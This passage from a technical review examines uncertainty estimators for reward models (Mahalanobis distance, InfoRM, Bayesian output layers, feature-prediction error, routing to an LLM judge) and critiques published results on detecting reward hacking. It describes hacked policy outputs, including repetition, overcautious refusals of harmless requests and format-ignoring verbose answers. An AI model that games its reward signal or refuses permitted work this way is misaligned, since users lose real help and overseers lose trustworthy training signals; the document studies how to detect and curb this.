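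Podolskiy et al. (2021) applied the distance to short utterances in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* and found that it beat other methods by 1 to 5 per cent in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a larger distance than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50 per cent is chance. They attribute the improvement to fine-tuning, which gives utterances from the training domain similar representations.

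The house numbers were easy to detect because they look nothing like animals or vehicles. Detection is harder when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones, and *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) examined why the plain distance fails there. Most features may be unrelated to what makes an input unfamiliar, yet together they dominate the distance. The paper proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance, which takes the squared distance to the nearest class and subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. Features that vary in the same way within every class contribute about equally to both terms and cancel. The change raised AUROC by up to 15 per cent on a genomics benchmark.

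Plain Mahalanobis distance still performs poorly on such inputs. In tests with a small image classifier, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 69 per cent for it and 80 per cent with an adjusted covariance. Best-of-N is much closer to this case than to the house numbers, because candidates for the same prompt come from the same language model and usually have the same subject.

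Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended out-of-distribution detection to summarisation and translation. These tasks have no classes, but the relative distance can still compare a Gaussian fitted to the task's own examples with one fitted to a broad range of text. They used their detector for selective generation, in which the system returns outputs likely to be good and abstains on the rest. A developer could likewise use distance to abstain on prompts whose candidates all lie far from the reference set.

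### What a class could be in a reward model

A reward model has no classes in its output, but developers can group the responses in its training data in several ways. Grouping them by the obvious labels, "preferred" and "rejected", works poorly because the labels only compare two answers to the same prompt. A rejected answer to an easy question may be better than the preferred answer to a hard one, so the two clusters overlap heavily. The relative version is no better, because with a shared covariance matrix, the squared distance to the rejected mean minus the squared distance to the preferred mean is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A linear output layer has the same form, so the developer would get a second reward score instead of an uncertainty estimate.

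Grouping by type of task, such as mathematics, code or safety, makes more sense because it corrects a problem a single Gaussian has with unusual prompts. Suppose one feature tracks whether a response is about tax, and most of the reference set is ordinary chat. A precise answer to a tax question lies 3 standard deviations from the mean on this feature, while a vague answer that hardly mentions tax lies only 1 away. If the answers are otherwise alike, a penalty on distance favours the vague one. If distance were measured from the mean of other tax answers instead, the precise answer would probably be closer.

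A developer could also subtract the average feature vector of each prompt's responses, both when fitting Σ and when measuring candidates. This removes whatever the candidates have in common and leaves the differences that matter for selection. The size of the effect depends on how much a feature varies between prompts. Suppose its variance is 9 between prompts and 1 among answers to the same prompt. An answer that differs from the others by 3 is then three standard deviations away if Σ includes only the variance within prompts, but less than one if Σ includes both. The method needs several responses for each reference prompt, and if most of the candidates share a flaw, it treats that flaw as typical.

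### Hacked responses in InfoRM's latent space

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence on reward models. It builds on their earlier reward model, *InfoRM* (2024), which compresses the features before scoring them. A language model processes the prompt and response, and an extra layer turns its output into the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for each of 128 or 256 latent variables. InfoRM samples a latent vector from these Gaussians, and a small network converts it into the score.

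Training combines the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on the KL divergence between each response's latent distribution and a standard Gaussian. A latent number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response adds no penalty and carries no information. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3 nats, multiplied by a weight of 0.1 in the best-performing version. Training therefore favors discarding any feature that doesn't improve predictions of the labels enough to offset its penalty.

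The random draw matters for the distance because it adds noise of a fixed size, which hides what remains of an irrelevant feature after training shrinks it. Without the noise, shrinking the feature to a hundredth of its size would leave D unchanged, because Σ⁻¹ would scale it back up. The noise also makes D slightly random, unless the developer averages over several draws.

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) on conversations. They then trained reward models on human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and optimised the language models with PPO. The reference set was made up of the fine-tuned models' responses before PPO. It therefore represented typical responses from those models, which may differ from typical responses in the reward models' training data.

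GPT-4 judged whether each response was hacked. A response counted as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. These failures are obvious to a reader. A fluent answer with a wrong fact or a faulty step in a proof would not count.

The hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the rest. In the plots, they form a separate group, while the other post-PPO responses lie among the pre-PPO ones. Miao and colleagues report the same pattern for all four language models on 15 datasets. They don't give an AUROC or error rate, so the separation is hard to compare with that of other methods. The covariance was essential in a comparison on Llama 2, where hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses. The hacked responses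 evidently deviate in directions where normal ones vary little.

Miao and colleagues use the distance to measure how far hacking has progressed in a language model. Their Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the model's responses that a chi-squared test flags at the 1 per cent level. During PPO with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training based on this signal gave a better model than adding a KL penalty, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the outputs. However, the 1 per cent level does not give the true rate of false alarms. The researchers remove outlying reference vectors to make the rest approximately Gaussian, which makes Σ smaller and all distances larger. They also transform the latent vectors in a way that makes hacked responses stand out more. MOP can still reveal a trend despite these changes.

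Their regulariser, IBL, subtracts γ·D from the reward during PPO. This is the penalised score r − λu, with γ as λ and the distance D as u. A γ of 0.1 worked best. GPT-4 compared the outputs of models trained on InfoRM with and without this penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each version, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Language model | Test prompts | With penalty preferred (%) | Without penalty preferred (%) |
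|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Helpfulness | 28.2 | 24.2 |
| Llama 2 | Harmlessness | 39.2 | 16.3 |
| Mistral | Helpfulness | 31.5 | 19.4 |
| Mistral | Harmlessness | 42.0 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 | Helpfulness | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 | Harmlessness | 43.6 | 17.9 |

The penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking. These comparisons are better evidence for the penalty than the low MOP reported, because a model trained to keep D small will produce few outliers in D. They also isolate the effect of the distance better than the paper's comparisons with ensembles, which change both the reward model and the penalty.

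Miao and colleagues support the regulariser with a proof that it equals a pessimistic estimate of the reward, the lowest that any plausible set of output weights would give. The proof assumes a linear output layer, which InfoRM doesn't have. It also treats the two responses in a comparison as independent draws from the original language model, but they aren't independent because they share a prompt. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, the difference between two answers has a variance of 2, but it would be 20 if the answers were independent. The proof therefore overstates how much the comparisons reveal about that feature's weight.

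### Ordinary reward models

Most developers don't use a reward model with a compressed latent space. Miao and colleagues checked an ordinary reward model and found that outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM, and that both MOP and the regulariser apply only to it.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the main finding because it comes from a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional plot that preserves which points are neighbours but distorts larger distances. A response can have a large Mahalanobis distance in thousands of dimensions without standing apart in the plot. A proper check would be to fit μ and a shrunken Σ to the ordinary reward model's features and measure how well D separates the two groups. Until someone does this, the InfoRM result shouldn't count as evidence for distances in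 ordinary features.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a more recent case study of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. It compared the hidden states of eight overoptimised responses with those of eight normal ones and found clear differences in how similar they were to each other. But these hidden states came from the language model being trained, not the reward model. They also changed considerably during training for the same prompt and response, so a reference set of such vectors would soon be out of date. This problem doesn't arise in best-of-N, where the weights are fixed.

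### From a trained model to N samples

Miao and colleagues detect hacking in a language model that training has already changed, whereas in best-of-N all the candidates come from the original model. If the reference set contains that model's responses to similar prompts, about 1 per cent of candidates, or about five in 512, will exceed the 1 per cent threshold whether or not any of them is hacked.

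The extreme failures may also be absent under best-of-N. PPO can turn a kind of response that the original model produces once in a million attempts into the standard reply. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as probable as before, so at N = 512 such a response would still appear for at most 1 prompt in about 2,000. Best-of-N more often selects a milder version, such as an answer with two unnecessary paragraphs, and its distance may be unremarkable. For 128 Gaussian features, D has a standard deviation of only 0.7 around a mean of 11.3, so differences unrelated to quality can easily hide a modest abnormality.

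*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found a similar contrast when it used disagreement between two reward models as the estimator. Very high disagreement was a useful sign of a poor response, and the researchers used it to find adversarial examples. But among ordinary samples from the supervised model, disagreement had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold score. Mahalanobis distance may behave differently, but an estimator that separates hacked responses from normal ones doesn't necessarily rank the normal ones by reliability.

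If the reference set consists of responses from the original language model, a large distance means that a response is unlike what that model usually writes. If it consists of the reward model's training comparisons, a large distance means that the response is unlike those the reward model has labels for, which is more relevant to whether its score is reliable. Yu and colleagues, who measure novelty by prediction error instead of distance, use the language model's own samples as the reference set. This works if the reward model is accurate on such samples, and fails if they are unlike its training data.

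### Distance and error

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that an optimised language model may produce responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, and that a reward model's accuracy on the original data doesn't guarantee accuracy on those responses. This is a reason to treat distant responses as unreliable, since the reward model can be wrong far from its data, but it doesn't show that the score of a particular distant response is wrong, or that it is too high.

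One difficulty is that the distance does not depend on the output layer. If that layer is linear, D² is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the squared number of standard deviations between the response's score and the average, and the second comes from directions in feature space that can't affect the score. With 128 Gaussian features and a score 3 standard deviations above average, the first part is 9 and the second is about 127. The first part penalises a high score for being high, and the second is unrelated to the score. By the earlier formula for noise in u, subtracting D would limit best-of-N to about 82 per cent of the attainable gold score, even with a perfect reward model whose scores have variance 1.

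However, a direction that doesn't affect the proxy score may still affect the gold score, and a reward model is also wrong when its score doesn't reflect a serious flaw. For example, if no training comparison involved fabricated references, the reward model may give them no weight, but a distance that includes the corresponding direction could still flag an answer that contains them. Most unused directions probably concern harmless differences in wording and subject, though. InfoRM's compression removes many of these, but may also remove a feature that would have revealed an unfamiliar flaw.

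Subject and length are the features most likely to dominate the distance, D, because they account for many of the differences between texts. Subtracting each prompt's average removes much of the variation in subject. For length, a developer could compare each response only with reference responses of similar length, or predict D from length and use the residual. Both length corrections also remove any indication D might have given that an answer is excessively long.

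Mahalanobis distance also doesn't distinguish unusually good responses from unusually bad ones. In the earlier example, the padded answer and the concise, informative one both had a distance of 6.3, so they receive the same penalty even though selection should avoid the first and find the second. This matters most on difficult problems, where a correct solution may be rare among the samples and unlike the others. A better estimate of Σ can't solve this, because the two answers really are equally unusual.

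Some information about direction has to come from the preferences. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' feature vectors as a local direction of improvement. It treats a new response as suspicious if its proxy score is higher than the preferred response's and the gain comes from a direction poorly aligned with this one. It then uses these cases to train a classifier, the Auditor, on the reward model's features. In the example, if preferred answers tend to contain more information, this rule could separate the two answers that D can't distinguish. But if labellers also preferred longer answers, length is part of the preferred direction, and a response that exploits it will seem well aligned.

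Distance in general is poor at detecting learned biases. A slightly padded answer of ordinary length, in a familiar style, is near the middle of the training data, so its distance is small however much the reward model overrates it. Measuring distance from the original model's responses instead can help in some cases. Excessive caution was one of the three kinds of hacking in Miao and colleagues' tests, and refusals are probably much more common in harmlessness data than among the original model's ordinary responses. Such refusals could therefore be outliers relative to those responses while being typical of the reward model's training data. Distance from the original model's responses can reveal a bias that training has amplified, but it would be little help in detecting one that those responses already share.

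Label noise barely affects the distance D, because μ and Σ depend only on feature vectors. Σ is an average, so once its estimate is stable, collecting ten times as many examples from the same distribution leaves D nearly unchanged, even though the reward model's scores should become more reliable. A Bayesian output layer uses a closely related formula but sums over the training data instead of averaging, so its uncertainty shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

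## Bayesian output layers and feature-prediction error

A Bayesian output layer treats the reward model's output weights as uncertain. The training comparisons rule out some weights, and the uncertainty estimate u is the spread of the scores that the remaining plausible weights would give a response. Feature-prediction error, a newer method, measures how badly a second network predicts the reward model's features for a response, and doesn't use the output weights.

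### A posterior over the output weights

Suppose the score is r = wᵀz, a weighted sum of the features z, and everything in the reward model except w is fixed. For comparison i, let d_i be the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. The Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded label is s_i = sigmoid(wᵀd_i). The prior over w is usually a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/τ for each weight. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of the s_i, and because of the sigmoid it has no simple formula.

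The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. The first step is to find the most probable weights, which amounts to ordinary training with weight decay. The second is to measure how sharply the log-probability curves around that peak. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the curvature is

H = τI + Σ s_i(1 − s_i) d_i d_iᵀ,

and the Gaussian has covariance H⁻¹. The score of a response with features z is then also Gaussian, with standard deviation

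u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

Each comparison adds to H only along the direction in which its two answers differ. The factor s(1 − s) gives close comparisons the most weight. It is 0.25 when the reward model scores the two answers equally and about 0.01 when it gives one answer a 99 per cent probability of winning, so the first comparison gets about 25 times the weight of the second.

This u is a Mahalanobis distance in all but name. If s(1 − s) has about the same value c for all M comparisons and the prior is weak, H is roughly cM·S, where S is the average of d dᵀ, and

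u² ≈ zᵀ S⁻¹ z / (cM).

The distance is measured from zero instead of from a mean, and its covariance comes from differences within pairs. Dividing by cM makes u shrink as comparisons accumulate and puts it in the same units as the score, so a value of λ that suits one reward model is more likely to suit another. But when choosing among candidates with a single trained reward model, cM is constant, so rescaling λ can replace the division. The Bayesian head then ranks candidates by uncertainty almost exactly as a Mahalanobis distance would if its covariance came from answers to the same prompt.

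### Four estimators on one linear head

With a linear output layer, the square of every uncertainty estimate is a quadratic function of the features, and the methods differ in which directions in feature space they penalise.

| Estimator | u² | Large penalty | Little or no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | zᵀ Cov(w) z | Directions in which the heads' weights differ | Directions in which the heads agree, rightly or wrongly |
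| Dropout before the head | p/(1 − p) × Σ w_j² z_j² | Features with large weights | Features with weights near zero |
| Bayesian head | zᵀ H⁻¹ z | Directions in which compared answers seldom differed | Directions with many close comparisons |
| Mahalanobis distance | (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) | Directions in which reference examples vary little | Directions in which they vary widely |

An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. A reward model has 1,000 training comparisons and three uncorrelated features with mean zero. The first tracks the subject, has a variance of 9, and is always the same for both answers in a pair. The second tracks length, has a variance of 1, and varies freely between answers to the same prompt. The third tracks fabricated references, which are rare, so its variance is only 0.01. The output weights are 0, 0.8 and 0.1. With τ = 1, s(1 − s) = 0.2 and p =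 0.1, a response that departs from zero by 2 on just one feature gets these values of u:

| Feature | Dropout | Bayesian head | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Length | 0.53 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Fabricated references | 0.07 | 0.89 | 20 |

The Bayesian head and the Mahalanobis distance nearly agree on the two features on which candidates can differ. Both give the fabricated references about nine or ten times as much uncertainty as the length, whereas dropout gives the length more uncertainty than the references. With 100,000 comparisons, the Bayesian figures for length and references fall to 0.01 and 0.10, and the other two columns do not change.

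An ensemble of heads can approximate the Bayesian column if each head trains on its own resampling of the comparisons. But five heads can differ in at most four independent directions out of perhaps 4,096, so each candidate's u is a rough estimate. The Bayesian formula gives the whole covariance matrix without sampling.

No comparison provides any information about the weight in the subject row, so the prior alone determines u, and the same amount is added to every candidate's variance. This weakens a penalty on the standard deviation. Suppose the amount is 25 for candidates C and D from the earlier example, whose scores were 3.4 and 3.1 and whose standard deviations were 1.5 and 0.5. The standard deviations become 5.22 and 5.02, and D overtakes C at λ = 1.5 instead of 0.3. A penalty on the variance avoids this, because the 25 cancels when the candidates are compared. A developer who prefers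 the standard deviation can first subtract the candidates' average feature vector from each z, as with the centring of ensemble scores.

Even with centred features, u can be small when the reward model is wrong. If labellers consistently favoured longer answers, thousands of comparisons support the weight on length, so u is small for a long answer however much the reward model overrates it. Label noise also has little effect on u. The posterior assumes that some w reproduces the labellers' preferences. If a reward model's features don't encode whether a stated distance is correct, it can't learn to check distances from any number of comparisons, but u still shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

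### Laplace-LoRA and best-of-N

A Bayesian treatment can cover more than the output layer. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to a reward model's LoRA weights, the small trainable matrices described above for ensembles. They approximated the score as a linear function of these weights near their trained values, so the formula for u stays the same except that the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights replaces z. The gradient with respect to the output layer's weights alone is z. With LoRA weights in earlier layers, two responses with the same final features can have different gradients, and so different values of u.

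The test followed Coste's design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a proxy of 70 million and N up to 12,500. The ordinary proxy's gold score peaked and then fell at large N. Subtracting a multiple of u improved the gold score considerably, but Yang and colleagues present the results as curves and do not state the size of the gain.

Penalising the variance worked about as well as penalising the standard deviation, and perhaps slightly better at smaller N. When the penalty weight was raised as far as 30, the standard-deviation version deteriorated more.

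An ensemble also clearly beat the single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty improved the ensemble further. That second result is more informative than a comparison with one reward model, because the ensemble already had the benefit of averaging. However, Yang and colleagues treat the members' scores as independent in the combined penalty, so five members with a standard deviation of 1 each have a combined standard deviation of 0.45. The formula doesn't include the disagreement between the members' scores. If the members share an error, a larger ensemble lowers the penalty without reducing that error.

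As in Coste's experiment, the labels contained no human habits for the proxy to pick up, which suits the method. But the test was also hard, because a proxy a hundred times smaller than the gold model probably can't reproduce its preferences with any weights, and the posterior doesn't account for this error. The researchers also trained without weight decay, so the prior entered only when they computed the covariance, and the trained weights were not quite at the peak that the approximation assumes.

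Among later Bayesian work, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as an unknown quantity and updates its distribution from a few demonstrations supplied at inference time.

### Confidence intervals from last-layer features

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a similar formula that works with any trained reward model. They define

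u = b√(zᵀ A⁻¹ z), where A = κI + Σ z zᵀ.

The sum runs over every response in the preference data, both preferred and rejected. The small constant κ makes A invertible, and b sets the width of the interval. They invert A once, after which each response requires only a matrix multiplication. They reason that pretraining gives a language model features that generalise widely, whereas the output weights are less reliable because they depend entirely on the preference data.

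They derive the formula as a bound on the gap between proxy and true reward, assuming an infinitely wide network. But A contains the features of single responses, whereas H contains feature differences. In the example, 1,000 comparisons supply 2,000 responses, and u/b is 0.015 for the subject, compared with 2.0 for the Bayesian head. The comparisons provide no information about the subject's weight, because changing it wouldn't change any predicted preference. A confidence interval for that weight therefore shouldn't shrink, and the claimed bound doesn't hold in such directions.

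For best-of-N, this error does little harm and may help. All candidates for a prompt share its subject, so a small u in the subject direction avoids the offset that obscured the difference between C and D. The ratio u/b is 0.045 for length and 0.44 for references, again a difference of about a factor of ten. Except for the constant κ and the missing mean, the method computes a Mahalanobis distance fitted to the reward model's training responses and divides it by the square root of the number of responses.

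Zhang and colleagues tested whether u rises when the proxy score and the gold score diverge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, reversed 30 per cent of the labels, and then optimised a language model with PPO and no KL penalty. u rose as the gap between the two scores widened, on both assistant conversations and Reddit summaries. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are roughly the size of the proxy, followed the gap less closely. On the summaries it didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five such models didn't help.

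These results concern averages over batches of responses as training proceeds. Any quantity that drifts during PPO will correlate with a gap that also grows during PPO, whether or not it distinguishes good responses from overrated ones in the same batch, as best-of-N requires. Uncertainty can also rise while the proxy and gold scores still agree. This happened on the summaries between steps 100 and 500, when the paper's appendix reports a sharp rise in uncertainty from an alternative method, a Gaussian process fitted to 2,000 training responses.

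They also subtracted u from each response's reward during PPO, this time with human preference data. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three people judged the pairs where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. On 200 conversation prompts, the penalised model won 67 comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 summaries it won 50 and lost 30. It also beat PPO with the penalised ensemble of smaller models, but that comparison changes both the reward and the uncertainty estimate, so the larger reward model may explain the result.

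The main method in the paper, AdvPO, gave better results than this penalty. It uses the least favourable output weights for the language model's responses as a whole, while the ordinary penalty uses the least favourable weights for each response separately. Uncertain directions can then cancel across responses, which makes AdvPO less cautious. This cancellation doesn't occur in best-of-N, which returns a single response per prompt. But best-of-N can use another part of AdvPO, which measures uncertainty relative to a reference response, such as a good human answer, by subtracting the reference's features from z. Like centring, this removes whatever the two responses share.

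### Sending uncertain comparisons to a judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that the uncertainty of a single Bradley-Terry score is not well defined, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. The objection applies to the subject row of the table but not to the difference between two candidates' scores, which is all that best-of-N uses.

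Their solution is a model that reads both responses together and predicts which is better. Its output layer is an approximate Gaussian process. The layer turns the features of the pair into a long vector φ of cosines with random frequencies, applies a linear head to φ, and computes the covariance with the formula for H above, using φ in place of d. Because cosines are bounded, u levels off far from the training data, whereas with an ordinary linear head it grows in proportion to z. The researchers also limit how much some layers can stretch distances, so that distances between features remain meaningful.

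If the uncertainty u exceeds a threshold, this method sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and uses its verdict instead of subtracting u from the reward model's score. Subtracting u would lower the score of an uncertain response even if the reward model had underrated it.

The pairwise model had 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,766 comparisons. To test whether choosing pairs by u was useful, Xu and colleagues compared it with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

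| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge (%) | Chosen by u | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Sending every pair gave 92.3 per cent on RewardBench and 88.1 per cent on RM-Bench, a harder set designed to expose biases towards style. Sending the most uncertain 9.2 per cent of pairs therefore achieved 38 per cent of the possible gain on RewardBench, while sending the most uncertain 10.7 per cent achieved only 18 per cent on RM-Bench.

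This is fairly direct evidence that u is higher where the model ranks pairs wrongly, but some of the effect may come from differences between subjects. With 44.1 per cent of RM-Bench pairs sent to the judge, the model achieved 63 to 72 per cent of the possible gain in each of chat, mathematics and code. The same pattern would appear if u only separated those subjects from safety, where the model was already right 91 per cent of the time. An estimator that only distinguishes subjects would be useless for best-of-N, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

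Xu and colleagues used the router in reinforcement learning and did not test it in best-of-N. A knockout among 512 candidates takes 511 comparisons, so sending a tenth of them to the judge would mean about 50 calls per prompt. Shortlisting a few candidates by their penalised scores and sending only the uncertain pairs among those to the judge would require fewer calls.

### Predicting the reward model's features

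Feature-prediction error comes from research on exploration in reinforcement learning. In random network distillation, a method from 2018, one network has fixed random weights and a second network learns to predict its output on the situations an agent has visited. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar situations, and the agent receives it as a bonus for exploring. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the error from the reward score, an approach they call caution, and they replace the random target with the reward model's own features.

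The predictor is a separate ten-layer transformer that learns to predict the hidden state at the reward model's tenth layer. In most versions, its blocks are simpler than the reward model's. It trains on at most 5,000 responses that the language model has written to ordinary prompts, without preference labels. For a new response, u is the squared distance between the predicted and actual hidden states. The reward model already computes the actual hidden state when it scores the response, so the main extra computation is one pass through the predictor.

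A linear predictor shows how the method relates to the other four. Suppose that both the target and the predictor are linear functions of some input features, with covariance Σ and mean zero. Gradient descent on the squared error shrinks the initial error along a direction with variance v by a factor of about e^(−kv), where k is the learning rate times the number of steps. If the initial errors are random, the squared prediction error is then roughly proportional to

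zᵀ e^(−2kΣ) z.

The Mahalanobis distance has Σ⁻¹ in place of the exponential. Both penalise directions in which the reference responses vary little, but the exponential never exceeds 1. A direction with almost no variance therefore can't dominate the estimate as it can with the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance.

The formula also suggests that a predictor can be trained for too long. With variances of 4 and 0.25 and k = 1, the error shrinks to 2 per cent of its initial size in the first direction and 78 per cent in the second. At k = 20 it is below 1 per cent in both, so it barely distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar responses unless a response moves in a direction that never varied. Real predictors are far from linear, but they have a similar problem. The target is an exact function of the text, so a sufficiently good predictor would have no error on any response, familiar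 or not.

When Yu and colleagues varied the predictor, copies of the reward model's architecture had a reconstruction loss of 0.127, about half that of plainer predictors. But the copies were less accurate at N = 512, at 78.4 to 80.2 per cent against 81.3 to 82.2 per cent. A developer therefore can't choose the predictor by its loss and needs gold scores, at least for a few hundred prompts. Deeper targets seemed to help, with accuracy rising from 77 per cent at two layers to 84 per cent at ten, but that test had only 100 problems.

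### Results up to N = 512

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then applied it without retraining to MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The gold score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

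| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalised score | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Lowest u, ignoring the reward | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at N = 512. The paper's larger figure of 15.5 per cent compares the best penalised accuracy at any N with the unpenalised accuracy at N = 512. When each method uses its best N, the gain is 3.3 points. The paper also describes penalised accuracy as rising steadily with N, but the table shows it falling by 1.5 points from its peak.

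Most of the improvement came from u. Selecting the response with the lowest u, and ignoring the reward score, was within a point of the penalised score's accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 and better on the other two benchmarks, with twice the accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard. The experiments treat the penalty weight λ as a mixing weight, and the paper's list of settings gives 0.8, so u counts four times as much as the reward. (The accompanying text gives 0.2, but accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was only 72.5 per cent with that setting.) The reward score therefore had only a modest influence on the choice, and it lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard.

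Random targets performed much worse. With the original random network distillation, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 did not exceed 74.9 per cent at any λ, compared with 81.0 for reward-model features in the same test. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target has to contain meaningful features. This is plausible, and it may help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether random network distillation works as a penalty in offline reinforcement learning. But the test doesn't show that the features must come from a reward model. Features from an ordinary language model might work as well, and if they did, u would have little to do with the reward model's errors.

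### Typical answers and answer format

The predictor learns from the language model's own responses, so a low u does not necessarily mean that a response resembles the reward model's training data. OpenAssistant's preference data consist of general conversations, while the predictor was trained only on solutions to school mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues say that reusing the reward model's training prompts would be ideal, but even then the responses would come from the language model.

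Choosing the most typical of 512 answers may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the reward model. The language model generated its answers at a temperature of 1, which produces a fair number of improbable words and arguments that go wrong. Discarding unusual answers has much the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature. It also resembles majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and often works well in mathematics. The comparisons include neither lower-temperature sampling nor majority voting, although both take less compute than training a predictor.

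Answer format offers a more specific explanation. The GSM8K prompt told the language model to finish with four hash marks followed by the number. In the paper's first example, the answer with the highest reward among 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked this ending. The penalty dropped it to 996th place and raised a short, correct answer with the required ending from 976th to first. In two further examples in the appendix, one wrong answer with a high reward miscalculates the interest on a loan and the other miscounts birds. Neither has the required ending, though both of their correct counterparts do.

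Yu and colleagues write in their appendix that on easier problems, most responses contain the correct answer but some ignore the required format, and selecting on u alone at least filters those out. If a correct number in the wrong format counts as an error, u can raise accuracy without detecting any faulty reasoning. Applying a one-line rule that discards answers without the hash marks would show how much of the 9.6 points remains. The paper reports neither this test nor the share of errors that come from format alone.

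The low scores on the other benchmarks raise the same suspicion. At N = 1 there is nothing to select, so all methods have the same accuracy, which can't exceed the lowest peak in the column. A single answer from the language model was therefore correct at most about 11.5 per cent of the time on MATH-500, compared with up to 77 per cent on GSM8K. Harder problems explain part of the gap. Strict marking of the final line, or answers cut off at the limit of 1,024 tokens, may explain some of the rest. Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to 1.7 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard to the reward model's learned biases on unfamiliar problems. The collapse could also occur because the reward model scores answers in conversational prose higher, and the marking then rejects them.

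The penalty can still help, since u moved selection away from verbose answers that ignored the instructions, which the reward model wrongly preferred. But like Mahalanobis distance from the original model's responses, it doesn't protect against flaws that the language model's typical answer already has, such as a common misconception that it repeats in most of its samples.

In the paper's final appendix, Yu and colleagues compare caution on GSM8K with the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues, Soft Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. Performance declined less at large N with caution than with ordinary best-of-N, and adding any of the three other methods to caution left stability about the same. None of those three methods estimates the uncertainty of an individual response, and Yu and colleagues do not test ensembles, dropout or Mahalanobis distance. The lack of a Mahalanobis test matters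 most, because a developer could fit a mean and covariance to the same layer's features for the same 5,000 responses in minutes, without training a second network.

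## Tests of which method flags unreliable scores

Most papers on these estimators compare one of them with a reward model that has no uncertainty penalty. A few compare several, but they measure success in different ways, and an estimator can rank first on one measure and near last on another.

### What a test can measure

Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match outcomes. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, groups comparisons by the reward model's probability that one answer is better. It then averages the gaps between the probability in each group and the share of labels that agree. This average gives almost no information about which individual predictions are wrong. Suppose a reward model ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly and gives its choice a probability of 80 per cent every time. Its calibration error is zero, but nobody could tell from those probabilities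 which fifth of its choices are wrong.

A more useful measure is the error among the cases with the lowest uncertainty. If u carries no information, this error is about the same as the error on all cases. Xu and colleagues ran a version of this test on their pairwise reward model, sorting the pairs into ten equal groups by u and computing the accuracy in each. Accuracy tended to fall as u rose, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench. However, RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, and with that many, a rank correlation of only 0.2 is enough to give such a p-value.

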